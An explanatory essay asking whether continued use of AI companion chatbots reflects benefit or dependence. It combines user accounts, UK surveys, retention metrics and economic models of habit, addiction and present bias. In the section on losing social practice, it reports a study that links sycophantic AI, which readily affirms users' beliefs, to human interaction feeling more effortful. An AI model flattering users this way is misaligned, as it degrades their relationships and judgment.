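# Does Long-Run Retention of AI Companion Users Indicate Wellbeing or Dependence?

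## What retention measures and why it is read in two ways

Companion chatbots are AI programs that people use for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. Many users keep using them for months or years. The companies that make them track retention, the share of a group of new users who are still active after a given time. Investors and product teams usually take high retention as evidence that a product is worth having. People who worry about dependence can take the same figure as a warning, because someone who finds it hard to stop also keeps coming back.

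Lonnie DiNello, a 48-year-old graduate student in Connecticut, is one such user. The Boston Globe's *She was lonely and depressed. Her ‘beautiful little AI family’ changed everything* (2025) describes her first year with characters she built on ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. She began in December 2024, several months into a severe depression, by dictating a message about feeling alone. A year later she had three AI boyfriends, a father figure, his sister and a young son, all living in an imaginary whaling village. She turned to them daily, sometimes for hours and sometimes only to say good night.

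One reading is that she came back because it helped. Her mood improved over the spring and summer, and she stopped taking antidepressants under a psychiatrist's supervision. She worked harder at her training as an art therapist and was socializing more than she had in years. An old friend told the newspaper that they talk as much as before, but he worries about her less.

Events from the same year also support the opposite reading. When the chatbot's style changed one morning in spring, she panicked and typed that she had not realised how much she needed it. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind her characters, with GPT-5. She tried to adjust but couldn't, and she cried with relief when the company restored the old model to subscribers paying $20 a month. In October she deleted her Tinder account because she now preferred an evening with her AI family to the risk of feeling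 abandoned after a date.

The $20 a month fits either account, since a person might pay it because she values the service or because she cannot face going without it. Her recovery does not settle the matter, because she was also in therapy and at graduate school during those months, and nobody can observe how that year would have gone without the chatbot. A therapist who had treated her wrote, in a letter DiNello requested for the newspaper, that she had become calmer and more hopeful. The letter added that her remaining task was to make the AI characters complement her ties with real people instead of replacing them.

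### Companion and assistant chatbots

The American Psychological Association defines AI companions as systems "specifically designed to simulate human companionship", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Does loving an AI companion sound crazy?* (2026). That fits dedicated apps such as Replika, whose users can choose a relationship type and write a backstory for the character. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* reports that such apps tend to charge $10 to $20 a month for extra features, and that Replika reserves some relationship types, such as partner or spouse, for paying users. Read strictly, though, the definition excludes DiNello's companions, which run on a product that OpenAI sells for general use.

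Defining the terms by use as well as by design is more useful. A companion chatbot is one that people build or use mainly for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. An assistant chatbot is a general-purpose one that people use mainly for tasks and information, though some also confide in it. The same account can move from one category to the other. DiNello first used ChatGPT to edit her LinkedIn profile. Tait (2026), in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners*, interviewed a woman who started using AI in 2023 for tasks such as working out the calories in her dogs' food, and who by November 2025 was exchanging declarations of love with a customised version of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. A log of her visits alone would not show when her use changed.

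Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults before enrolling them in a randomised trial. Over the previous twelve months, 33% of the whole sample had turned to AI at least once for company, social contact or emotional support, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose systems such as ChatGPT were used for this by 68%, and systems designed for companionship by 5%. According to a caption in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which presents the same survey, these last two figures cover only participants who reported some companionship use, and each person could name several products. Users of dedicated companions therefore make up about 2% of the full sample.

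Enock and Margetts (2026) found a much larger number in *Large Language Models in the UK*. They surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025, and 20.2% said they had used an AI companion at least once. Their question covered lifetime use instead of use within a year, and their survey took place some months later. Of those who had tried a companion, 31.1% had done so only once or twice, and just 7.6% used one daily, about 1.5% of all respondents.

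Both teams recruited through Prolific, an online panel whose members are probably keener on AI than the general public. In Enock and Margetts's sample, 92.7% had used a large language model, compared with 58% of the UK public in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that they cite. The 33% may well be too high for the UK as a whole. DiNello is a heavy user even among regular companion users. In an MIT Media Lab survey of 404 regular users, described in Scientific American, only 15% logged on every day and 42% a few times a week, and more than 90% kept their sessions under an hour.

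### How companies compute retention

The calculation starts with a cohort, the group of people who first used a product in the same day, week or month. If *N*₀ people start and *N*ₜ of them are active at time *t*, then

*R*(*t*) = *N*ₜ / *N*₀

is the retention rate at *t*. Day-1, day-7 and day-30 retention are the values of *R* one, seven and thirty days after first use. Plotted against time, they make a retention curve. Churn is the share of users who leave during a period. A steady loss of 5% a month leaves 0.95¹², or about 54%, of a cohort after a year.

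Two other common measures are the ratio of daily to monthly users and subscription renewal. The ratio divides the average number of people active on a day by the number active at any time in the month, so a ratio of 0.2 means that the average monthly user was active on six days out of thirty. It doesn't track a cohort, so a product that replaced all its users each month with equally active ones would keep the same ratio. Subscription renewal counts people who keep paying, whether or not they open the app.

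Whether a user counts as retained depends on how the company defines "active" and when it measures. For example, a hypothetical user might buy a one-year subscription on a Sunday, chat every evening until the following Saturday, then chat only on Sundays, and stop for good after ten weeks.

| Definition of "retained" | This user |
|---|---|
| Active on day 7 | Retained |
| Active on day 30 exactly | Lost (day 30 is a Tuesday) |
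| Active at any time from day 30 to day 59 | Retained |
| Active at any time in the sixth month | Lost |
| Subscription still running in the sixth month | Retained |

The choice of starting group matters as much. In *Retention Is All You Need*, Rodriguez and Immerman (2025), investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, observe that AI products attract many "tourists", who sign up out of curiosity and leave within a couple of months. They propose measuring retention from month 3 instead of month 0. Suppose 1,000 people start paying, 400 still pay at month 3 and 320 at month 12. Retention at one year is 32% on the old base and 80% on the new one. (Their own curves track revenue retention, which can rise above 100% if the remaining customers spend more.) The later base makes sense for an investor forecasting income, but it is flawed as evidence about users' welfare because it leaves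 out everyone who quit before month 3, including anyone the product served badly.

Rodriguez and Immerman warn that annual contracts can make retention look better than it is, since those customers cannot easily leave. They trust monthly billing more, but it can also mislead in individual cases. The Star's *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it* (2026) recounts how a woman who goes by Ayrin fell in love with a ChatGPT persona called Leo in the summer of 2024 and spent up to 56 hours a week with him. By the end of the following March she was barely using ChatGPT but still paying $200 a month for it, according to a New York Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Falling out of love with a chatbot* (2025). In billing terms she was still a retained customer of the most valuable kind, though she had made new friends and was developing feelings for one of them. Her eventual departure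 counts as churn, although The Star describes her as having found something more fulfilling.

Tenure, or how long a person has used a product, is different from retention. Enock and Margetts found that 55.5% of people who use language models at least weekly had started more than a year earlier. That group excludes people who started and then quit, so 55.5% is not the share of new users who are still using language models a year later.

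### Preference, habit, attachment and dependence

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) gives the favourable reading of retention. The company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because it takes returning as a sign that the product is "useful enough to come back to". It also says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. These ideas are compatible for someone who asks a quick question every morning, but harder to reconcile for someone who comes because she is lonely, since she might have less reason to return if the chatbot worked.

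The favourable reading rests on revealed preference, the idea that people value what they freely choose, in proportion to what they give up for it. A woman who pays for a gym and gets up at six to use it gives better evidence that she values exercise than one who only says so. Sara Megan Kay, who discovered Replika in 2021 and calls her companion her husband, makes the case for chatbots in Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026). She says most people who choose AI companionship know what they are getting into: "We're lonely, not stupid." Her point deserves weight, because an outsider who overrides five years of her choices needs a better source of knowledge about her life than she has.

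The inference weakens when past use changes present desire. This is called habit formation, whether or not the habit is harmful. A new runner finds the first weeks a chore, but after six months a missed run feels wrong. Cigarettes also create a desire for more. Some formal economic models describe a person who foresees the habit and is right to take it up, while others describe a person who ends up using more than she would have chosen. A habit of daily conversation with an AI companion could resemble either running or smoking.

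A self-control problem is a conflict between a choice made beforehand and a choice made in the moment. A smoker has one if he decides at breakfast not to smoke that day but buys a packet at six. So does a person who means to chat with an AI companion for ten minutes before bed and is still typing two hours later. Her usage record includes the two hours but not her intention to stop after ten minutes. This makes revealed preference hard to apply, because her plan and her behaviour express conflicting preferences.

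Attachment is an emotional bond, and losing a good one hurts, as when a close friend moves abroad. DiNello's panic in the spring is therefore good evidence of attachment but much weaker evidence of harm. Kirk and colleagues make a similar point about growing attachment: in long human relationships the early excitement fades while the bond deepens, which is healthy as long as the relationship continues to bring benefits. A bond with a chatbot also doesn't have to crowd out other bonds. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal* describes a trucking manager who took his ChatGPT companion on a Valentine's date one year, spent the next Valentine's Day with his long-term girlfriend, and still talks to the chatbot. Any harm may come from what attachment exposes users to, such as a software update that changes their companion overnight. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, whom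 The Boston Globe interviewed, calls attachment a "psychological vulnerability".

Dependence means continuing to use something beyond what one would choose in advance or on reflection, or after its benefit has gone. The standard example is the long-term smoker who now gets little from a cigarette except relief from wanting one. Psychologists describe such cases as a split between wanting, the drive to seek an experience, and liking, the pleasure it gives. Frequent use alone does not establish dependence. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night is not dependent in this sense if they still benefit and would endorse the habit on calm reflection, with a fair view of the alternatives.

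Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes, which differs from how pleasant a given hour is. A hard run can be miserable and still improve a person's month. Researchers usually measure wellbeing with questionnaires. Kirk and colleagues used the WHO-5 for general wellbeing, the PHQ-GAD-4 for depression and anxiety, the UCLA-8 for loneliness and the Lubben-6 for social connection. They recorded mood separately, before and after emotional conversations. Companies' retention figures don't include any of these measures.

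### What the question asks

Judging a user's welfare from her continued use of a chatbot requires a comparison with the life she would have had without it, which differs from user to user. In Scientific American, Rose Guingrich, a psychology researcher at Princeton, asks of heavy users, "What are these individuals' alternatives and how accessible are those alternatives?" An hour with a companion affects a user's welfare differently if it replaces an hour of lying awake than if it replaces dinner with friends.

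The comparison also has to specify how much use is in question. A person can benefit from having the chatbot but be harmed by the third hour she spends on it every night, so using it less would help her, though losing it altogether would hurt. She would count equally toward the day-365 retention rate whether she used it for three hours that day or five minutes.

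## Models in which a lasting habit is a good choice

A person who foresees how a habit will change her can be right to take it up and keep it for decades. If AI companion users choose with this foresight, their continued use is good evidence that the chatbot is worth having, even if the habit does some harm.

### Consumption capital

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, tried to explain habits without assuming that tastes change. Someone who listens to a lot of good music usually wants more of it later. In their account, her desire to appreciate music stays the same. She produces appreciation from listening time and skill, and listening builds the skill, so each later hour yields more appreciation. They call the accumulated skill "consumption capital".

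In their terms, a habit is beneficial if past consumption adds to this capital and harmful if it reduces the capital. Their example of a harmful habit is euphoria produced with heroin. Each high makes the next harder to reach, so a user who insists on something close to the old effect takes more heroin but gets less euphoria.

Stigler and Becker list "close contact with some persons" as an addictive good alongside cigarettes, alcohol and heroin, so the idea extends easily to an artificial companion. A user might chat with it in order to feel understood, but a usage log records only the hours she chats. If her hours double over a year, she may be getting more from each hour, or she may need two hours to get what one used to give her. If the habit is beneficial, her hours could even fall while she gets more out of them, just as a trained listener can get more from one concert than a novice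 gets from three.

They also proposed that a strong response to price suggests a beneficial habit and a weak response suggests a harmful one. Becker's later work with Kevin Murphy undermines this test, because in their model the long-run response to a lasting price change is larger for more addictive goods, including harmful ones.

### Becker and Murphy's theory

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, assume that a person's utility at any moment depends on her current use *c* of a habit-forming good, on her other spending, and on a stock *S* of past use. The stock grows with use and fades at a constant rate δ:

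d*S*/d*t* = *c* − δ*S*

She plans all her future use to maximize her lifetime utility within her budget, knowing how today's use will affect the stock. She therefore considers a "full price", which is the market price plus the money value of any future harm, or minus the value of any future benefit. "Rational" here means only that she follows one consistent plan, even if she cares very little about the distant future.

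A larger stock affects her present choice in two ways. It can make another hour of use more rewarding, but it can also raise the full price, because further additions to the stock do more damage, or bring less benefit, than earlier ones. When the first effect outweighs the second, using more today leads her to use more tomorrow. Economists call this adjacent complementarity, and Becker and Murphy make it their definition of a potential addiction. Near a steady level of use, the condition is

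(σ + 2δ) α_cS > −α_SS

where σ is the rate at which she discounts the future, α_cS is the amount by which the stock raises the reward from extra use, and α_SS, a negative number, measures how quickly the stock's own effects worsen. Impatient people meet the condition more easily, as do people for whom the effects of past use fade fast. The condition doesn't depend on whether the stock makes life better or worse overall, so it applies to jogging and religion as well as to heroin.

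In a steady state, use replaces what fades from the stock. If complementarity is mild, the steady state is stable, so a person drifts back to her old level after an unusually heavy month. If complementarity is strong, the steady state is unstable and works as a threshold. Someone slightly above it uses more and more, perhaps until she reaches a higher level that is stable, and someone slightly below it gradually stops. Few people then keep up a small, regular amount. Becker and Murphy say that cigarettes and cocaine fit this pattern, while drinkers are spread more evenly between light and heavy use. Companion chatbots look more like alcohol, since most people in Enock and Margetts's survey who had tried one had used it more than a couple of times but less than daily. A single survey can't show how many of them were increasing or reducing their use.

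A threshold also means a temporary event can have a permanent effect. Becker and Murphy give the example of a soldier who starts using heroin under the stress of the Vietnam War and comes home with a large enough stock of past use to keep him using, though he would never have started in peacetime. In fact, most veterans who had been addicted did stop. Similarly, someone who turns to a companion chatbot after a bereavement or divorce might still talk to it every night long after the worst of the loneliness has passed.

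Some critics objected that the theory implies that addicts are happy, when real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy answer that people often become addicted because something has made them unhappy, and that they would be even unhappier if someone prevented them from using. The first point is sound and also applies to chatbots. If heavy users are lonelier than other people, that does not show that the chatbot made them lonely. The second point follows from the assumption that addicts choose well, so it can't be evidence for that assumption.

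The theory also explains why people quit strong addictions "cold turkey". When complementarity is very strong, there is a critical level of the stock near which moderate use is worse than either heavy use or none. Just above that level, a person does best to keep using heavily, because heavy use later makes use today more rewarding, while just below it he does best to stop, because use today is worth much less without later use. A small event that takes him across the line can therefore make him stop overnight, accepting a large short-term loss for a larger long-term gain. For a companion user, the event might be a new friendship, a price rise or an update she dislikes.

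### The quadratic form

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, use a simpler version of the theory to study smartphone apps. Time runs in periods, such as weeks, and two equations describe the user:

*s*(*t*+1) = ρ(*s*(*t*) + *x*(*t*))

*u* = (η/2)*x*² + ζ*xs* + φ*s* + (ξ − *p*)*x*

The first describes how the habit stock builds and fades. The second gives her utility in one period, or how good that period is for her overall.

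| Symbol | What it does |
|---|---|
| *x* | Use in the current period |
| *s* | Habit stock, the fading total of past use |
| ρ | Share of the stock and of current use that carries over to the next period (from 0 to just under 1) |
| η | A negative number that makes each extra hour less rewarding than the one before |
| ζ | How much the habit stock adds to the reward from an extra hour now |
| φ | How much the habit stock adds to her life, or takes from it, whether or not she uses the product now |
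| ξ | Appeal of the first hour to someone with no habit |
| *p* | Price of an hour |

Allcott and colleagues' full model also includes temptation, an extra pull at the moment of choice, and projection bias, which means choosing as if today's habit will not change. Without these two additions, the model reduces to Becker and Murphy's case. For the social media, video and browser apps in their experiment, they estimate ρ at about 0.3 over three weeks. By their estimates, an extra minute of use a day for three weeks adds about 20 seconds a day over the next three weeks and 6 seconds a day over the three after that.

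ζ and φ are easy to confuse because both describe effects of past use. If ζ is positive, a woman who has talked to a companion every night for a year gets more out of tonight's conversation than a newcomer would, perhaps because she and the companion share a history. If φ is positive, the year of conversations has also improved the parts of her life that don't involve the companion, and if φ is negative, it has damaged them. A high ζ keeps people coming back, but the sign of φ determines whether the habit is beneficial or harmful in Stigler and Becker's sense.

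### Learning to confide and losing practice

Suppose a shy man practises talking about his worries with a chatbot and then finds he can talk about them with his sister. He keeps that ability on days when he doesn't open the app, so his φ is positive. Psychiatric Times (2026) lists social-skills practice among the uses of AI companions, for example for people with social anxiety or autism. Comfort on a lonely evening comes from the conversation itself, so it belongs to ξ. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites earlier research that companions can relieve momentary loneliness by making users feel heard. This supports a high ξ but doesn't establish the sign of φ.

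Suppose a woman talks to a companion on the evenings when she used to see friends, and gradually finds it harder to be with them. Her φ is negative, and her ζ is probably positive because the chatbot becomes more appealing by comparison as she finds other people harder. *Self-Expansion Through AI* also cites studies in which heavy, emotionally dependent use displaced human contact and made loneliness worse, particularly for people who already had little support. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) suggests a mechanism in which someone who gets used to a partner that is always available and centred on their needs may find the give and take of human relationships more burdensome. One participant said that talking to her AI companion had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend.

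That is one user's account, but there is also experimental evidence. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five studies with 3,075 participants, one of which lasted three weeks. They found such a shift with sycophantic AI, which readily affirms whatever users believe. This suggests that φ depends partly on how a company designs its chatbot.

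A numerical example shows what the sign of φ changes. Let *x* be hours per evening and a period be one week. The chatbot is free, ρ is ½, η is −4 and ζ is 1. Both users plan ahead and care about future weeks as much as the present one. The model then implies that use settles at

*x** = [ξ − *p* + φρ/(1−ρ)] / [−η − 2ζρ/(1−ρ)] = (ξ + φ)/2

The ratio ρ/(1−ρ) is the total that an hour of use adds to the stocks of all later weeks. A positive φ raises use as a price cut would, and a negative φ lowers it as a tax would. A larger ζ multiplies use by shrinking the denominator. Once the denominator reaches zero, no moderate level of use is stable.

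In this example, the shy man has ξ = 1 and φ = 1, so the chatbot has little immediate appeal for him but does him lasting good. The woman has ξ = 3 and φ = −1, so it appeals to her strongly but does her lasting harm. Zero in the table is the utility of someone who never starts using the chatbot.

| | The man (φ = 1) | The woman (φ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per evening, first week | 0.72 | 0.72 |
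| Utility, first week | −0.31 | 1.12 |
| Hours per evening, long run | 1 | 1 |
| Utility, long run | 1 | 1 |
| Utility in the first week after losing the chatbot | 1 | −1 |

The two users' use is the same every week. His first week is a chore and the benefits come later, as they do for a new runner. Her first week is her best, and her utility then declines to the same level as his. Both were right to start, since each ends up better off every week than someone who never did. A negative φ is a drawback she foresaw and accepted, as someone might accept a long commute for a job she likes.

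If the chatbot disappears, he keeps what he learned, which fades only gradually. Until her social life recovers, she is worse off than if she had never started. Allcott and colleagues could not separate φ from ξ in their data because either one can explain the same level of use. They therefore say they cannot do a full welfare analysis, even though their experiment recorded screen time in detail.

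### An assistant user whose skill fades

A translator who hands more and more of her drafts to ChatGPT may lose some fluency. This loss makes her ζ positive, because the assistant saves her more time as her own drafts get weaker, and her φ negative, because she does worse whenever she has to work alone. If someone asks her after two years what the assistant is worth, she will compare it with working unaided at her present level and truthfully say that it is worth more than ever. The benefit is smaller, and may be negative, when she is compared with the translator she would have been if she had kept practising.

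Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model this process. Their learner improves at the tasks she does herself and loses skill as she delegates. If she always delegates the same share, her skill settles at a single level. With the decay rate they use in their illustrations, delegating half of all tasks leaves her at a third of the maximum. If she instead delegates more whenever the AI does better than she does, she settles at either full skill with no delegation or no skill with everything delegated. Her starting point determines which, much like the threshold in Becker and Murphy's theory, and a more capable AI enlarges the range of starting points that lead to the loss of skill. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) similarly shows that more AI assistance lowers a worker's long-run skill, assuming that the assistance substitutes perfectly for the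 worker's own effort.

Huang and Vishnoi's learner considers only whether she or the AI performs better today, so she can end up doing worse than if she had never had the AI. A planner like Becker and Murphy's would also take the lost skill into account. She might keep practising, or she might reasonably let the skill go, as most people have done with long division. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models this kind of foresight in an employer, who can accept lower output now by keeping workers involved in tasks that AI does better, so that they are more skilled later.

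### Finding out too late

*Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret* (Orphanides and Zervos, 1995) shows how people who consider the future consequences of what they do can still come to regret it. In its model, an addictive good harms some people more than others, and people don't know how susceptible they are. Each person has a belief about her own risk and revises it sensibly as she uses the good.

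Suppose a companion chatbot is worth 10 to most people, but one person in twenty is prone to a harmful attachment and loses 100. Someone who knows only these odds expects to gain 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so it makes sense to try it. A prone user learns that she is prone by using the chatbot, and by then her past use may have built a habit so strong that continuing is better for her than stopping. She regrets starting and wishes she had judged the risk differently, even though each choice was the best she could make with what she knew. Orphanides and Zervos find that prone people who believe "it could not happen to them" are the most likely to develop a harmful addiction.

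This weakens the inference from retention to benefit even among fully rational people. The users who remain after three years could include both people who benefited from taking the risk and people who were harmed by it. It also means that an honest warning helps a prone person before she starts but gives her no new information after three years.

In a later paper, *Myopia and Addictive Behaviour* (1998), Orphanides and Zervos assume that past use makes people care less about the future. People who started out alike can then become either short-sighted addicts or far-sighted abstainers. If this happens with chatbots, impatience among long-term users could be a result of their use rather than the reason for it.

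### Advance notice of a price rise or a shutdown

The theory predicts that when present and future use reinforce each other, people who plan for their habits, unlike those who don't, will use less now if they learn that use will become expensive or impossible later. Becker and Murphy add that earlier notice should have a larger effect, because people have more time to reduce the habit they built up through past use.

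In the example above, suppose the company tells both users that the service will close at the end of this week. Each cuts back from an hour an evening to 45 minutes, because an hour tonight no longer makes next week's conversations more rewarding. A user who never thinks ahead would continue as usual until the service closes. An announced retirement date for a model, or advance notice of a higher subscription price, could provide a natural test of whether users think ahead.

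The test is harder to apply to AI companions, however, because users may want to say goodbye, just as people often see more of a friend who is about to move abroad. The quadratic model doesn't account for this, so a rise in use after a shutdown notice would not prove that users lack foresight. A price rise is a cleaner case because users can keep their companion by paying more.

Smith and Tasnádi (2007), in *A Theory of Natural Addiction*, judged that later studies had largely confirmed the prediction. Allcott and colleagues found much less foresight with phone apps. When people knew they would soon be paid to use the apps less, they cut back beforehand by only about 12% as much as the fully forward-looking model implies.

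Becker and Murphy relied partly on how smokers responded to health news. They cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34% eleven years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking in 1964. They also note that smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975, although the harm was decades away. This is good evidence that many smokers cared about their future health, but weaker evidence that they planned for the habit itself. Becker and Murphy concede that those who kept smoking may have been more short-sighted than those who quit.

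### Regret and failed attempts to quit

As Gruber and Köszegi (2001) describe the theory, people recognise that a good is addictive and use it anyway because the gains exceed the future costs. But many addicts say that they want to stop, try, fail, and try again. *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* tries to explain why people knowingly do destructive things that they often feel powerless to control without costly treatment. Learning, as in Orphanides and Zervos's model, can explain why people regret having started. It doesn't easily explain why a smoker throws away his cigarettes every Sunday and buys more every Monday, because he learns little each week that he didn't already know.

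Becker and Murphy reply that quitting is difficult and that nobody knows in advance which method will suit them. A smoker might fail with a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging, before finding something that works. They compare a smoker who says he wants to quit but can't with a single person who says she wants to marry but can't. In their view, each will act once they find a way to make the long-term gain outweigh the short-term difficulty. Bose and Makris (2010) offer another defence in *Compulsive and Addictive Consumption*. In their account, people have random cravings and don't fully know what causes them, so they can relapse repeatedly while choosing as well as their knowledge allows. *Stochastic Control of Addiction with State-Dependent Jump Relapse* (2026) extends the theory to cases where random shocks to the stock lead to relapses and to cycles of abstinence and bingeing.

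These replies show that failed attempts to quit are compatible with foresight, but they work less well for people who try to restrict their own future choices. The user in Becker and Murphy's model follows a single plan, so she has no reason to pay for an app that locks her out of her companion at eleven. If stopping at eleven is best, she will stop without the lock, and if something important comes up just before then, she will want to be able to continue. She might pay for a support group that makes quitting less painful, but a lock only removes options. A user who buys one is therefore much harder to explain with this theory than a user who has deleted and reinstalled the companion app five times.

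## Models in which people use more than they would choose

A woman who pays for an app that locks her out of her companion at eleven expects to want something tonight that she rejects this morning. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, describes this kind of conflict with a simple formula. His consumers have present bias, which means that they give extra weight to what happens now over everything that happens later. At time *t* they try to maximize

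*u*(*t*) + β[δ*u*(*t*+1) + δ²*u*(*t*+2) + …]

where *u*(*t*) is how good period *t* is for them. The factor δ is ordinary patience, and it makes each further period count a little less than the one before. The factor β, between 0 and 1, shrinks the whole future by the same proportion. A person with β = 1 has no present bias and plans as Becker and Murphy's users do.

### A two-day example

Suppose a second hour of conversation on Tuesday night gives the woman a benefit of 6 at the time and a loss of 8 on Wednesday, when she is tired at work. Let β be 0.7 and δ be 1.

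| When she decides | Tuesday's pleasure | Wednesday's tiredness | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 | 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 | −1.4 | Stop after one hour |
| Tuesday night | 6 | 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 | +0.4 | Carry on |

She changes her mind between Monday and Tuesday night without learning anything new. On Monday the pleasure and the tiredness are both in the future, so β shrinks them by the same factor. By Tuesday night the pleasure is immediate, so β shrinks only the tiredness. Ordinary impatience would not cause this reversal. With β = 1 and δ = 0.7, she would also stay up on Tuesday, but she would have planned to.

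On Monday, then, she would give something up to remove Tuesday's choice. Laibson's consumers do this by holding savings in assets that they can sell only with a period's notice. A lock that takes a day to remove would work the same way, because if she started removing it on Tuesday night, it would not open until Wednesday. A lock that she could remove with one tap would not help, because she would remove it on Tuesday night. Laibson also argues that financial innovation may have made people worse off by making their savings too easy to reach. Similarly, moving the companion from her desktop to her phone could leave her worse off, even though she uses the phone version every night.

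### Present bias joined to habit

In *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, Gruber and Köszegi replace the discounting in Becker and Murphy's theory with Laibson's and leave the rest unchanged. They distinguish "sophisticated" people, who know that they will be present-biased in the future, from "naive" people, who expect to follow their plans.

The new model predicts much the same behaviour as the old one. Present-biased people also cut back before a price rise they know is coming, as long as the good is addictive enough. Earlier studies had treated this as support for Becker and Murphy. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, a 1990 paper that estimated their model on American adults, concluded that smokers do not behave myopically. Gruber and Köszegi ran a cleaner test with American birth records from 1989 to 1996, which include how much each mother smoked. Smoking fell after states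 had passed cigarette tax increases but before the increases took effect. This rules out the idea that smokers ignore the future, but it cannot show whether they stick to their plans. In principle, Gruber and Köszegi could have estimated β by comparing how much people cut back at different times before a price rise, but their estimates were too imprecise.

Their case for present bias therefore rests on other evidence. Of American high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% of them had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who expected to quit were smoking five years later, compared with 72% of those who didn't. In one experiment, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above a daily limit. Someone who always follows their original plan would have no use for such a penalty, or for a lock on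 an app.

Some companion users report similar trouble. *Frictionless Love* (2026), a study of 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities, lists repeated failed attempts to quit as a sign of behavioural addiction. But people who post about AI companions are not typical users, and failed attempts to quit are weaker evidence than torn-up money.

The two theories differ most over welfare, since they can predict the same amount of smoking but imply different answers about whether it is too much. In Becker and Murphy's, a smoker has already weighed the harm to himself, so a tax should cover only the harm to others. In Gruber and Köszegi's, he imposes costs on his later selves that he has not fully counted, which they call "internalities". They value the life lost from smoking one pack at $30.45. With β at 0.9 per month, a modest bias, the smoker already counts nine-tenths of that cost, which leaves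 about $3 uncounted. A sophisticated smoker also cuts down now to make later restraint easier, so the best tax is below $3, but Gruber and Köszegi still put it at a dollar or more per pack.

A present-biased person might try to limit their use without government help. Gruber and Köszegi doubt that the market will help much, because whenever one firm can profit by selling a self-control tool, another can profit by helping people get around it. Someone who blocks one companion app can download another.

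### Temptation and projection bias

Allcott and colleagues get similar predictions by adding three quantities to the quadratic model from the last section.

| Symbol | What it does |
|---|---|
| γ | Temptation, an extra pull toward each hour of use at the moment of choice |
| γ̃ | The temptation she expects to feel in future periods |
| α | Projection bias, the weight she puts on the assumption that today's habit stock will not change |

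In each period, she chooses her use *x* to maximize

*u* + γ*x* + α(future utility if the habit stock stays as it is) + (1 − α)(future utility with the habit stock she forecasts)

The term γ*x* affects the user's choices but doesn't count toward her utility. Becker and Murphy's rational model is the special case in which α, γ and γ̃ are all zero.

The woman in the last section's example found the chatbot strongly appealing, but it did her lasting damage (ξ = 3, φ = −1). She settled at an hour an evening. Suppose she also feels a temptation of γ = 2.8. As before, someone who never starts has a utility of zero.

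| | No temptation | γ = 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per evening, first week | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| Hours per evening, long run | 1 | 2 |
| Utility, first week | 1.12 | 0.19 |
| Utility, long run | 1 | 0 |

If she is unaware of the temptation (γ̃ = 0), she keeps planning as if she will not feel it, and so underestimates her future use. Even after years at two hours an evening, she expects to use the chatbot for about 1 hour 17 minutes an evening next week, and then uses it for two hours again. She sees no point in a lock, because she expects to cut down without one.

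If she is fully aware (γ̃ = γ), she correctly forecasts two hours. She also knows that she would choose less in advance, so she is willing to pay for a lock that limits her to one hour. Economists call this willingness commitment demand. A partly aware person should want some limits and still underestimate her use, and Allcott and colleagues found both among smartphone users. A user who turns down a lock may therefore face no temptation, or may be unaware of the temptation she faces.

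Without a lock, the aware and unaware women in this example use the chatbot for the same amount of time every week. The aware woman's use tonight doesn't affect how much next week's overuse will harm her, so foreseeing it gives her no reason to change what she does tonight. A researcher could not tell the two women apart from their usage logs, although only one of them would pay to cut down.

Temptation can cause overuse without eliminating the benefit. With γ = 1.4, the woman overuses the chatbot, at an hour and a half an evening, but her utility is 0.75, so she is still better off than if she had never started. In a 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues make this point about social media, which people can use more than they would like and still value highly.

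Projection bias is a different mistake. Allcott and colleagues mention a finding that people are more likely to buy a convertible on a sunny day, as if the weather would last. A companion user with this bias might correctly forecast, if asked, how tonight's conversation will change her desire for the next one, as the smartphone users did with their apps. But she would still ignore that change when she chooses.

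Projection bias can lead to too little use as well as too much. The shy man in the last section gained a lasting ability to confide in people and settled at an hour an evening. With full projection bias (α = 1) and no temptation, he ignores that gain and settles at 20 minutes, which lowers his long-run utility from 1 to 0.56. The woman with full projection bias and no temptation still settles at an hour, because the two effects she ignores, the damage to the rest of her life and the boost to her later conversations, cancel out.

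### Use triggered by mistake

*Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) proposes that people often use addictive substances without weighing the harms at all, whereas a person who gives in to temptation weighs them too lightly. The theory has three premises: addicts often use by mistake, past use makes people more sensitive to the cues that trigger these mistakes, and addicts understand this and try to manage it. A cue such as the smell of smoke can put a person into a "hot" mode, in which he uses the substance regardless of his preferences. *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain*, an early version of the theory, explains that the cue changes how the brain represents the choice but does not change the person's preferences.

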